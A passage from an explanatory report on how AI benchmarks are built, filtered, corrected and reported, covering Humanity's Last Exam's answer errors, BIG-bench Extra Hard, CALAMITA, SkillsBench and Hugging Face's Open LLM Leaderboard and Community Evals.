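Here a₁ to a₂₃ are the accuracies in percent. The choice of average changes the ranking. The first column below is a plain mean calculated from the published task scores. The last column is for Extra Hard Mini, a smaller version with 20 questions per task, which Kazemi and colleagues score by ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Plain mean | Harmonic mean | Mini |
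|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 54.3 | 44.8 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 35.2 | 6.8 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.0 |

DeepSeek R1 ranks below Gemini 2.0 Flash mainly because it scored zero on two tasks. Scoring 5% on both would have doubled its harmonic mean to about 13.5 but raised its plain mean by less than half a point. Kazemi and colleagues reasonably want to reward models that are competent at everything, but they also found that many scores below the level of guessing came from models that ran on too long and never produced a final answer. A limit on output length can therefore determine a model's rank. Mini and full scores are not comparable either, despite their similar names.

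Extra Hard was still in use in September 2026, when *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reported the harmonic mean as its official metric.

### Faults in the tasks

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several leading models 200 questions from each of three BIG-bench tasks, then inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Nine of the 600 questions were badly written, all in the same task, and none had a wrong answer in the key. That compares well with the 27 faulty questions the same audit found among 300 from a popular set of school mathematics problems. But programs had generated the BIG-bench questions, so the audit is weak evidence about tasks that people wrote by hand. The method also misses any faulty question on which every model agrees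 with the key.

Vendrow and colleagues deleted the nine questions from their revised copy but did not change the original task, so anyone using the original is still testing models on those questions.

Kazemi and colleagues describe more basic problems with Hard. Guessing scores well because eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another five have at most five. Some questions can also be answered by a shortcut. In the Geometric Shapes task, which asks what shape a list of drawing commands produces, the answer is "triangle" whenever the list contains exactly three line commands. A model can learn that rule without knowing what a triangle looks like. Kazemi and colleagues wrote Extra Hard instead of changing the tasks in Hard, so old scores on Hard remain comparable with new ones, although its tasks still have these faults. Terminal-Bench, which automates part of its task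 review, repairs its tasks and gives the repaired set a new version number.

### CALAMITA: central testing with the contributors' help

CALAMITA is an Italian benchmark organised by the Italian Association for Computational Linguistics. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) describes BIG-bench as the closest earlier project. More than 80 people from 31 institutions, including journalists and publishers, produced CALAMITA's 22 challenges, which contain 95 subtasks.

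Research groups first sent CALAMITA's organisers short proposals. The organisers accepted 22 of 26, judging whether the data would be originally Italian, whether the group could realistically create it and whether the idea was sound. They did not consider novelty or practical usefulness. BIG-bench's reviewers asked for novelty, but omitting that requirement makes sense for CALAMITA, because a familiar kind of test may never have existed in Italian except as a translation from English.

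Each group then sent a dataset, a technical report and, for every subtask, a short specification giving the prompt, answer type and metrics. At least two organisers reviewed each report. If a subtask had several metrics, its proposers chose the main one for the leaderboard. The proposers know best what a good answer looks like, but they could also choose the metric that makes their challenge look most interesting.

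A team of seven, mostly students, turned the proposers' specifications into code for a shared harness and ran the models on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. This let people without programming experience take part and kept most settings the same across tasks. For multiple-choice questions, the harness calculates the probability the model assigns to each option, adjusts for the option's length and takes the most probable one as the answer. Open-ended answers were harder to score. When a model produced a badly formatted answer, the team often had to agree with the proposers on what would still count, and Nissim and colleagues warn that such decisions can change scores considerably.

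The organisers also built in a round of corrections. They tested two models and showed the results to the proposers, who looked for mistakes in how their tasks had been set up. The organisers fixed these and reran the tests. They later added two more models and sent the full outputs of all four to each group, which wrote a one-page error analysis. A BIG-bench reviewer could read a task before accepting it, but many faults become visible only in the models' answers, and whoever wrote a question is most likely to notice them.

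CALAMITA also rewarded contributors more generously than BIG-bench did. In addition to co-authoring the joint paper, each group published its own technical report in the proceedings of a national conference.

Nissim and colleagues sort the challenges into eight categories of ability, such as factual knowledge and translation, instead of declaring an overall winner. A challenge can belong to several categories, and the 22 challenges have 47 category assignments in total. Because the categories overlap, one faulty challenge can distort two or three scores.

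CALAMITA now accepts new tasks continuously and is recruiting more people for its testing team. The team can run the four models it tested earlier on each new task because their weights are public. However, this takes computing time, and the first rounds relied on a grant of 10,000 GPU-hours.

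## Humanity's Last Exam: questions chosen because models failed them

BIG-bench's reviewers had to judge whether a task was too hard for current models. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions, automates that judgement. Its website tests every proposed question on several leading models and rejects it if they answer correctly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a data company, launched the benchmark in January 2025 and maintain it. They and their contributors describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026).

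The public set has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. It covers more than a hundred subjects, but 41% of the questions are mathematics. About three-quarters require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

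### From submission to the final set

A contributor submits the question, the answer, a written solution, the subject, and their name and institution. The question must be original, have one clear answer and be hard to look up online. It may draw on unpublished research.

The website then tests the question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if the question has no image. Every model must get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model may get a multiple-choice question right, since it could have guessed. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the maintainers encouraged contributors to adjust the question, for example by adding options.

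Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field assessed the questions that the models had failed. Each question received one to three reviews, and its contributor could revise it in response. Organisers and reviewers then picked the final set from the questions rated good or outstanding.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts logged on the website | more than 70,000 | – |
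| Questions that defeated the models | about 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 | 46% |
| Final public set | 2,500 | 42% |

The maintainers also keep a private set of questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones. After the launch, the maintainers accepted late contributions, which produced thousands more submissions and a second private set.

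Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author, as in BIG-bench. These were strong incentives to find questions that models fail, but they did less to encourage accuracy, because reviewers mainly checked that questions followed the guidelines and did not have to confirm that each solution was correct.

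The harness prompts each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence level. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the official one, and the overall score is the percentage of answers marked correct. The instructions to o3-mini forbid solving the problem or arguing for a different answer. This keeps the marking consistent, but it also means a model loses the point whenever it is right and the official answer is wrong.

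### How the filter changes the scores

Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two invented models, can each answer 40% of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and that whether one gets a question right is independent of whether the other does. The maintainers test only Alder and keep the 600 questions it fails. Alder then scores 0% on the benchmark, while Birch gets 240 of the 600 right and scores 40%. The two models are equally able, so the whole gap comes from the maintainers' choice to filter with Alder.

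Real models tend to know and miss the same things, which shrinks this gap. If Birch knew the same 400 answers as Alder, it would also score 0%. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in HLE's filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions at launch, barely above the 8.0% that o1, which was used in the filter, scored on the full set. This small difference gives little sign that R1 gained much from being left out, but one pair of models is not enough to be sure.

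The models used to filter questions scored above zero partly because their answers vary from one run to the next. A model that gets a question right half the time could fail it during filtering and then answer it correctly on the test. The maintainers left such questions in, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero are poor evidence of progress. They also acknowledge that the filter is partly responsible for the low scores, so GPT-4o's 2.7% at launch was not an estimate of how much academic knowledge it had.

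All models can also fail a question because its official answer is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts the next words and another accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both models were the same. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because the two steps use different chip routines that round numbers slightly differently. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, so a model that gave the correct answer would have been marked wrong, helping the question pass the filter.

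This can greatly raise the error rate. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had wrong official answers and that the models failed all of them. They would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The real figure may be lower, because some attempts were probably new versions of earlier ones and models sometimes make the same mistake as the contributor. But any filter that removes four-fifths of the submissions and almost none of the faulty ones will multiply the error rate by about five.

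### What the maintainers corrected

The set had 3,000 questions when Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) announced it in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The maintainers then ran a bug bounty, which rewarded people for reporting errors. They checked each report by hand, consulting the question's author where necessary.

They also looked for questions that a web search could answer. When a model failed a question on its own but got it right with a search tool, a person examined the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. According to Scale AI, these two clean-ups reduced the set to 2,500 questions.

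The maintainers had audited the questions before the release. They hired students from leading American universities to fully solve samples of 200 questions. Organisers, authors and students discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The first sample exposed common problems, such as open-ended wording and answers that depended on rounding, and the maintainers removed or revised similar questions elsewhere. From a second sample of 200, they estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the official answers. With a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21%.

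### FutureHouse's audit and the reply

FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, got a much worse result for biology and chemistry. Using human reviewers and AI analysis, it checked the benchmark's answers against published research and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). FutureHouse blamed the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question. It also released a vetted subset, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, and its download page lists 149 rows.

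The maintainers replied in *Nature* with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. When several experts examined each question and the author could respond, the disagreement rate was about 18%. When one expert's objection was enough to mark a question as faulty, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before a question counts as wrong.

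The maintainers also argued that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the options, while outside reviewers had sometimes looked for support for an open-ended answer. They added that other questions rely on contributors' own experiments, whose results a reviewer may not find in any publication. The first argument is fair, but the second is weaker, because nobody else can tell whether such an answer is correct, or whether a model was rightly marked wrong. Even at the lower figure of 18%, nearly one answer in five is in doubt.

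Researchers were still finding errors in September 2026. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, started with 228 physics-related questions and kept the 99 that had no image, required an exact answer and took several steps to solve. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of the 99. This 16% error rate, with an interval of roughly 10% to 25%, agrees well with the maintainers' estimate for the whole set. Three other questions described imaginary universes too loosely to have a single answer.

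### A corrected copy

Zhai and colleagues, who work on Qwen models at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately. Several leading models also tried each question eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision using the outside experts' judgments and the models' attempts. They approved 668 questions without changes.

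Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs for the faulty questions, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are marked as uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or checking the answer would take rarer expertise. Many revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so these counts overstate how flawed the original was as a test.

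Zhai and colleagues ran the text-only questions five times per model and averaged the results:

| Model | Original HLE | Corrected copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 points |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 points |

The corrections left these models in the same order but narrowed some of the gaps. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8.

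GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions with a revised wording or answer and 10 points overall, so those questions must make up roughly 26% of the text-only set. That is well above the maintainers' figure of 15.4%, partly because it includes questions with unclear wording as well as those with wrong answers.

The corrected copy may favour models, because the team used models' answers as evidence when repairing questions. This could have shifted some official answers towards those that models tend to give. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the revised questions right but, judging by the overall figures, only about 40% of the rest. That difference may also be because the rest includes the uncertain questions, some of which presumably have wrong official answers. Human experts made the final decisions on repairs, so the bias is a risk rather than a demonstrated fault.

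Wrong reference answers had also made models look more overconfident than they were, because confident, correct answers were marked wrong. HLE measures calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised questions fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections.

### Top scores and their limits in late 2026

Phan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that models could pass 50% by the end of that year. Scores rose quickly but stayed below 50% that year. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on the full set, and Gemini 3 Pro had the best score in Zhai and colleagues' February 2026 comparison, with 40.4% on the text-only questions. Newer models have since replaced these, so 40% is best read as a lower bound on the top score in late 2026.

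Faulty answers also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that knew every true answer would score about 85%. Two models scoring near that level could differ mainly in how often they happened to match a wrong answer. A model could reach 95% only by reproducing many of the errors, most likely after training on the published answers. The limit is uncertain, and Zhai and colleagues' corrections suggest that it may be nearer 75%.

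In *Nature*, the maintainers promised to update a version called HLE-Rolling regularly with corrections and new questions. They intended researchers to switch to it once models reached the ceiling of the original. Scores on an updated version are not comparable with scores on the original, because the questions differ. If new questions are again accepted only when current models fail them, the selection effect will return too.

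There is now also a shorter edition, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 refined and updated questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include an image. *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists HLE-Diamond as part of the company's overall index. A score on "Humanity's Last Exam" in late 2026 may therefore come from the original 2,500 questions, an update of HLE-Rolling, HLE-Diamond or the Alibaba copy, and it means little unless the source names the edition. Terminal-Bench makes this easy by numbering its versions.

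### The Last Translation Benchmark: proof that a person can do it

Contributors to the Last Translation Benchmark also look for items that models fail, but they must show that each one has a good solution. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 items in 109 languages from 260 contributors. Most contributors work with text, but an item can also be an image, a recording or a video.

The contributor chooses two languages, enters something hard to translate and writes a correct translation. The website then produces ten machine translations. The contributor looks for common mistakes in them and writes one or more verification rules that a good translation must satisfy. A language model checks every translation against every rule. The submission qualifies only if at least eight of the ten machine translations break a rule and the contributor's own translation satisfies them all.

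In one item, the English sentence reports that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine Czech word for "nurses", although the sentence implies that the nurses are men. The rule forbids that word. This also makes scoring easier, because a model that would have missed the problem when translating can still notice the forbidden word when given the rule.

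Another contributor who is fluent in the relevant languages reviews each submission before the maintainers accept it. This is a better check than HLE's original review in one respect, because the reviewer has a full human translation to judge. But each item has only one reviewer, and HLE's maintainers found that results depend heavily on how many experts look at a question. The contributor also writes both the human translation and the rules, so passing the automatic test shows only that the two agree.

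A translation scores a point if it satisfies every rule, and the benchmark reports the percentage of items passed. Items with more rules are harder to pass. If a system had an independent 90% chance of satisfying each rule, it would pass 90% of items with one rule but only 73% of those with three.

The filter affects the scores here too. At most two of the ten machine translations can pass each accepted item, so their average score can be no higher than 20% at the time of submission. The rules also target mistakes that those ten systems made, so a newer system could pass them while making different mistakes. Zouhar and colleagues state that the benchmark is for finding weaknesses and doesn't estimate how well a system translates ordinary text.

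Contributors become co-authors once they have ten accepted items, compared with one question for HLE. The benchmark still accepts contributions, but the maintainers publish fixed releases. The current one, LTBv1, contains the contributions accepted before 1 September 2026, so all systems evaluated on it are tested on the same items even as the collection grows.

### SkillsBench: a filter that favours a difference

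SkillsBench applies stricter checks to fewer, larger submissions. It tests whether agents work better with "skills", which are folders of instructions, and sometimes scripts or templates, for a particular kind of work. Each agent attempts each task with and without the relevant skills. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026, *SkillsBench*) received 400 candidate tasks from 142 contributors and kept 87, or 22%.

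Every candidate has to pass four automatic checks before a maintainer looks at it:

- The files have the required structure.
- A reference solution runs and passes the task's own verifier.
- An AI-text detector and a human label indicate that a person wrote the instructions.
- The skills do not give away the solution, for example by including the expected output or commands copied from the reference solution.

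A maintainer then spends at least 30 minutes on the review. The reference solution is the most useful of these safeguards, because a SkillsBench contributor has to supply a program that works, while an HLE contributor could submit a plausible but flawed written solution. The human review still has to catch any verifier that is too lenient or rejects other correct solutions.

The maintainers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, but did not require models to fail them. This creates a different selection effect. Suppose the skills add 20 points to the pass rate on half of 100 tasks and nothing on the other half. The average gain is 10 points across all the tasks, but 20 points if the maintainers reject the half where nothing changed.

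Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task under each condition. They averaged the attempts for each task and gave all 87 tasks equal weight. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Because of the selection, that 16.6-point gain probably overstates how much skills would help on typical work.

The results are more useful for comparing agents on the same tasks, as long as the comparison includes the harness. With skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of attempts in Google's own harness, Gemini CLI, and 52.8% in OpenHands, an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

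## Hugging Face leaderboards: from central testing to scores sent in by users

SkillsBench's maintainers ran the agents themselves. Hugging Face, a company whose website (the Hub) hosts public models and datasets, also used to run the tests for its Open LLM Leaderboard. From 2023 to 2025, anyone could submit open-weight models, whose trained weights are public, and the company tested more than 11,000 of them at its own expense. In 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals, in which users run the tests and send in the scores.

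### How the Open LLM Leaderboard worked

The leaderboard began with a failed attempt to reproduce other people's results. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, developers published scores without the code used to produce them, and most used prompts or settings that gave their own model the best chance. Hugging Face therefore ran every model itself, using a fixed version of the LM Evaluation Harness, a public code library from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. It ran the tests on its computing cluster whenever machines were free.

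The entry rules in Hugging Face's *FAQ* were light. A model had to work with a stable release of Transformers, the company's standard library for running models, so that submitters could not run their own code on the cluster. Submitters chose the numerical precision, so some models appeared several times. Hugging Face recorded who submitted each model and published the scores and examples for every task. It left out closed models because their owners can change them without notice and because it could not run them on its own machines.

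### Why LLaMA 65B had two MMLU scores

A shared harness makes scores comparable within one leaderboard, but not with scores from elsewhere. In 2023 users noticed that LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, scored far lower on the leaderboard's version of MMLU than in Meta's paper. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports results for the same models on three public versions of the test: the original code, the one in Stanford's HELM and the one in EleutherAI's harness. All three put five solved examples before each question.

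| | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line that names the subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Question:" before the question | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Choices:" before the options | No | No | Yes |
| What counts as the model's answer | The most probable of the four letters | The most probable next token, whatever it is | The most probable of the four full answers, letter and text |
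| LLaMA 65B's score | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |

An invented example shows how the scoring rules can disagree. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives the next token a 40% chance of being "The", 30% of being A, 15% of being B, and much less of being C or D. The original code compares only the four letters, so the model gets the point. HELM takes "The" as the answer and marks it wrong.

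EleutherAI's harness multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in each full answer. Suppose A is correct, the letters A and B have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.15, and the text after them has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01. The totals are 0.0003 for A and 0.0015 for B, so the model loses the point. Long answers tend to score lower because every extra token lowers the product. In practice, the harness adds the logarithms of the probabilities, and it can divide the sum by the number of tokens to offset the penalty. If A has ten tokens and B has five, the results are −0.81 and −1.30, so A wins.

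Hugging Face didn't test the prompts and the scoring rules separately. But the original code and HELM also differ in both, and their scores were within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models. The full-answer rule is therefore the most likely cause of the gap, though it may not be the only one. A user in the discussion *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* blamed a fault in how the harness split text into tokens for LLaMA models, and said it lowered scores by around five points on average.

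No fixed correction could convert one kind of score into another. Falcon 40B trailed LLaMA 65B by 6.6 points in HELM but led it by 3.9 points in the harness. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 25.6% in HELM, no better than guessing, and 33.3% in the harness.

Hugging Face had no easy way to choose the best method. Averaged over the eight models, the original code and HELM gave almost equal scores, about two points higher than the harness's. The original code may overstate the ability of weak models because it rules out every reply except the four letters. It also needs the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models don't always reveal. EleutherAI's volunteers rewrote their version to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

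### DROP and the cost of a rerun

Later that year the leaderboard added three more tests, including DROP, in which a model reads a passage and then counts, sorts or calculates something. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, an investigation of these scores, found faults in how the harness compared answers and where it cut them off.

The scorer measured how many words the model's answer shared with the official one. It first converted numbers to a standard form, so that 10 became 10.0, but not when a line break followed the number. A correct "10" then didn't match the official "10.0". The harness also ended every answer at the first full stop, which turned 12.25 into 12, and no model got a single decimal answer right. Stronger models also lost points for extra words, because they copied the pattern of the solved examples and went straight on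 from the answer to an invented new passage.

Hugging Face had stored the outputs, so it could cut each one at the first line break and score it again. The new scores agreed much better with the models' other results. But rescoring could not recover digits after a decimal point, because the models had not been allowed to write them. A proper repair meant rerunning more than half of the examples, and the update that introduced the three tests had already taken eight years of GPU time, or about 70,000 GPU-hours, seven times the grant that CALAMITA's first rounds relied on. EleutherAI had also copied the official DROP code, including its faults, so someone would have to write a new scorer first. Hugging Face removed DROP three weeks after adding it.

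Smaller faults took less work to fix. When users found a bug that had lowered the scores of about 150 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the maintainers reran that test for those models (see the discussion *About GSM8K Scores*).

### Contaminated and merged models

Users could also flag a model if they thought its position was unfair, for example because its developer had trained it on the test or copied someone else's model without credit. The developer could then defend the model in a public discussion. Outsiders seldom know exactly what went into a model, so users often flagged models on suspicion. In one case a maintainer gave the developers a week to examine their training data. They didn't seem to have done so, and the maintainer therefore flagged the model and left users to decide whether to trust it.

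Merged models, which combine the weights of several existing models and take little compute to make, were harder to judge. Hugging Face warned that they can do very well on tests without being as good in real use, and some highly ranked models had gone through more than 20 rounds of merging and further training. Merging can also spread contamination, because the new model's weights come from the models it combines.

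The leaderboard hid merged models by default, along with flagged and deleted ones. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 complained that this made merged models look suspect, even though gate369's own had often reached the top. The complaint was reasonable because merging broke no rule and visitors could easily have read the default as disapproval.

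### New tests in 2024 and a new scorer in 2025

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests at once. Models had reached the human baseline on three of them, including MMLU. Questions from two others, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, had got into some training sets, and researchers had found mistakes in MMLU's official answers. The six replacements were:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with ten options per question
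- GPQA, the expert science questions
- MuSR, long puzzles such as murder mysteries
- the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems
- IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as "include this keyword"
- BIG-bench Hard

The overall score became an average of results rescaled against chance, as in BIG-bench. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the change. Both the new tests and the new average contributed to these shifts, so the shifts don't measure how contaminated the old results were. Hugging Face archived the old scores and started the new table from scratch.

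Hugging Face also changed the order in which models were tested. Users had often submitted many variants of a model at once, and the cluster had tested them in order of arrival. After the change, users voted on which models the cluster should test first.

The largest correction, in February 2025, changed how the MATH problems were scored. The old scorer gave credit for a correct answer only if the model introduced it with "Final answer is" and ended with "I hope it is correct." It also failed to recognise many sets, intervals and matrices, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models in the new table with a more flexible program and described the results in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). On average, a model was credited with 61 more of the 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 points. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled,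 because those models usually put their answers in a box that the old scorer could not read.

MATH was one of six tests, so the average gain added less than a point to the overall score, and even a 30-point gain would have added only five. Some models still climbed 200 places or more, though the top four kept their ranks. The middle of the table was evidently so crowded that a model's rank there meant little.

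### Retirement

The leaderboard closed the next month. In a post on the Hub, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended specialised leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena and the GAIA test for agents. The argument was that sharing the work among many groups would be more sustainable than having one company test every model. Some of the tests, such as BIG-bench Hard, were also becoming less useful for comparing models again.

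In an angry reply, one user pointed out that the alternatives mostly ranked models from large providers and that amateurs no longer had a place to compare their own models with the official figures.

### Community Evals: the files behind a score

Hugging Face returned to the problem in February 2026, complaining in *Community Evals* (2026) that papers, model pages and testing platforms still gave different scores for the same model. Its new system collects these scores in one place and leaves the testing to others.

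The system relies on two kinds of file. A benchmark's maintainers add a file called eval.yaml to the repository that holds its questions (a repository is a folder with a full history of changes). Scores go into files in a folder called .eval_results in the model's repository, and the Hub gathers them into a leaderboard on the benchmark's page. Hugging Face must approve each benchmark. It announced a shortlist of four, and by March 2026 OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026), run by Hugging Face's evaluation team, covered 11.

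The eval.yaml file is meant to fix the test procedure, but how much it fixes varies. In *Evaluation Results*, Hugging Face's documentation for the system, the detailed example for Humanity's Last Exam identifies the question, image and answer fields, gives the instructions to the model and names o3-mini as the scorer. It doesn't set a temperature or a limit on the length of answers. The example for a mathematics contest contains little more than the names of a harness and a task. The format also has no field for the harness's version, which is a serious gap because LLaMA 65B's MMLU score changed by 15 points between versions of the test code.

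A results file can be even shorter, since it must contain only the benchmark, the task and the score. The date, the version of the questions, a link to the evidence and notes on the set-up are all optional. The documentation's examples include one score of 20.90 and another of 0.412, apparently a percentage and a fraction. If two contributors to the same benchmark used different scales, the better model could easily rank below the worse one.

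The missing version matters most when a benchmark changes. Humanity's Last Exam lost questions in a clean-up after its launch, so a score without a version could come from before or after the clean-up. The documentation describes no procedure for removing or marking scores from an older set of questions.

### What the labels mean

Anyone can propose a score for any model by opening a pull request on its repository. The score appears immediately, with a "community" label that stays while the request is open. If the model's author accepts the request, the score joins the author's own results and loses the label, so an unlabelled score is one the author has reported or approved. A "source" label links to evidence, which may be anything from a complete log to a paper with a single number in it. The evidence can also be a record in the shared format of Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition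 launched the same month.

The stricter "verified" label requires the evaluation to run on HF Jobs, Hugging Face's service for running programs on its machines, and to use the Inspect harness. The results file then carries a cryptographic token that the Hub can check, which protects well against invented or mistyped numbers.

Elsewhere, Hugging Face overstates what the label shows. The launch post calls it proof that a result can be reproduced, and Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* defines a verified result as one that has been independently verified. But under the stated condition, one valid run would be enough, and the developer could start it alone. The label also can't show whether the developer trained the model on the questions. Benchmarks that use a harness other than Inspect, such as the mathematics contest above, apparently cannot have verified scores.

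Neither the launch post nor the documentation gives the number of verified scores. Anyone could count them from the exported data, which mark each score as verified or not. Without a count, there is no reason to assume that a typical score is verified.

### Who settles a dispute

If someone disputes a community score, the model's author can close the pull request, which removes the score. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* adds that authors can also hide results. This gives the decision to the person with the most to lose from a low score. Suppose three outsiders test a model and get 61%, 64% and 67%. If the author closes the first two pull requests, only the 67% stays on display, which is a genuine score but the highest of the three. The repository's history can help readers who check it, but most will look at the leaderboard instead.

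Benchmark maintainers can also hide a model whose results they doubt, and restore it later. Hiding a model removes it from all of that benchmark's tasks, moves the other models up and takes the scores off the model's page. This option is fairly new, since Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* did not include it in March 2026. It is a useful check on authors who inflate their own scores, but neither procedure requires anyone to repeat the test, which would be the obvious way to settle a dispute about a score.

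Readers can retrieve each Hugging Face leaderboard through a programming interface, get a combined file for all official benchmarks, or embed a leaderboard in another website. An exported entry includes the score, its rank, who submitted it, any notes and the location of the results file. It doesn't include the date or the version of the questions, so readers still have to open the original files to compare scores carefully.

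### Kaggle: users write the tasks

Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, opened its own benchmarks to outsiders three weeks before Hugging Face did. It had previously hosted tests from research groups at companies such as Meta and Google. Aaron and Risdal (2026) explain in *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* that users can now write their own tasks and group them into a benchmark. Kaggle supplies the models, including closed ones from Google and Anthropic, free up to a quota. Tasks can involve images, tools, running code or a long conversation. Kaggle runs the tasks on the chosen models, stores the exact outputs and produces a leaderboard.

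Like BIG-bench, this suits someone with a good question and no budget, but it avoids the months of waiting for a joint paper. A company could test how well ten models handle its own kind of customer complaint. However, the announcement mentions no review of the tasks, so a wrong answer key or a faulty scorer can go straight into a public ranking. Other people can find such mistakes afterwards if they check the stored outputs.

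The quota may also encourage small tests, which have wide confidence intervals. Because closed models can change without notice, a result from last spring and one from today may come from different systems.

### Cost, coverage and comparability

| | Open LLM Leaderboard | Community Evals | Kaggle Community Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders send in | Open-weight models | Scores on approved benchmarks | Tasks |
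| Who runs the tests | Hugging Face | Anyone | Kaggle |
| Who pays for the computing | Hugging Face | Usually whoever runs the test | Kaggle, up to a quota |
| Which models can appear | Open-weight models that work with Transformers | Models with a repository on the Hub | Models that Kaggle offers, including closed ones |
| Where the procedure is the same | Across the whole table | Only where submitters used the same set-up | Within one benchmark |

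Community Evals is by far the cheapest for its host, so it can cover expensive tests that Hugging Face could never have run on thousands of models. But its coverage depends on what people choose to report, and developers are most eager to report good results. There is nowhere to post scores for closed models without a repository on the Hub, so the leaderboards leave out many of the strongest systems. They also show only base models unless the benchmark's maintainers choose otherwise. The amateurs who lost their place in 2025 can publish scores for their modified versions, but visitors may not see them.

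The old leaderboard was better than either successor for comparing open models. Its testing had serious errors, but they usually affected every model in the same way, and Hugging Face could correct them for all models at once. If a scorer on Community Evals is faulty, each submitter has to repeat the test or supply the outputs for rescoring, and some will have lost interest by then.

Verified scores could recover much of that advantage, and whoever wants the label would presumably pay for the computing. The rules would also have to require the version of the questions, the version of the harness and every setting that affects the answers. Until then, a difference of a few points between two models on a Community Evals leaderboard is worth taking seriously only if both results files link to full logs and the set-ups match.

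## MTEB: ranking models when tasks keep being added

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) also publishes results from outsiders, who must produce them with MTEB's software and record which versions they used. MTEB tests embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors, so a search engine can find relevant documents by comparing their vectors with the query's. Many chatbots look up documents this way before they answer.

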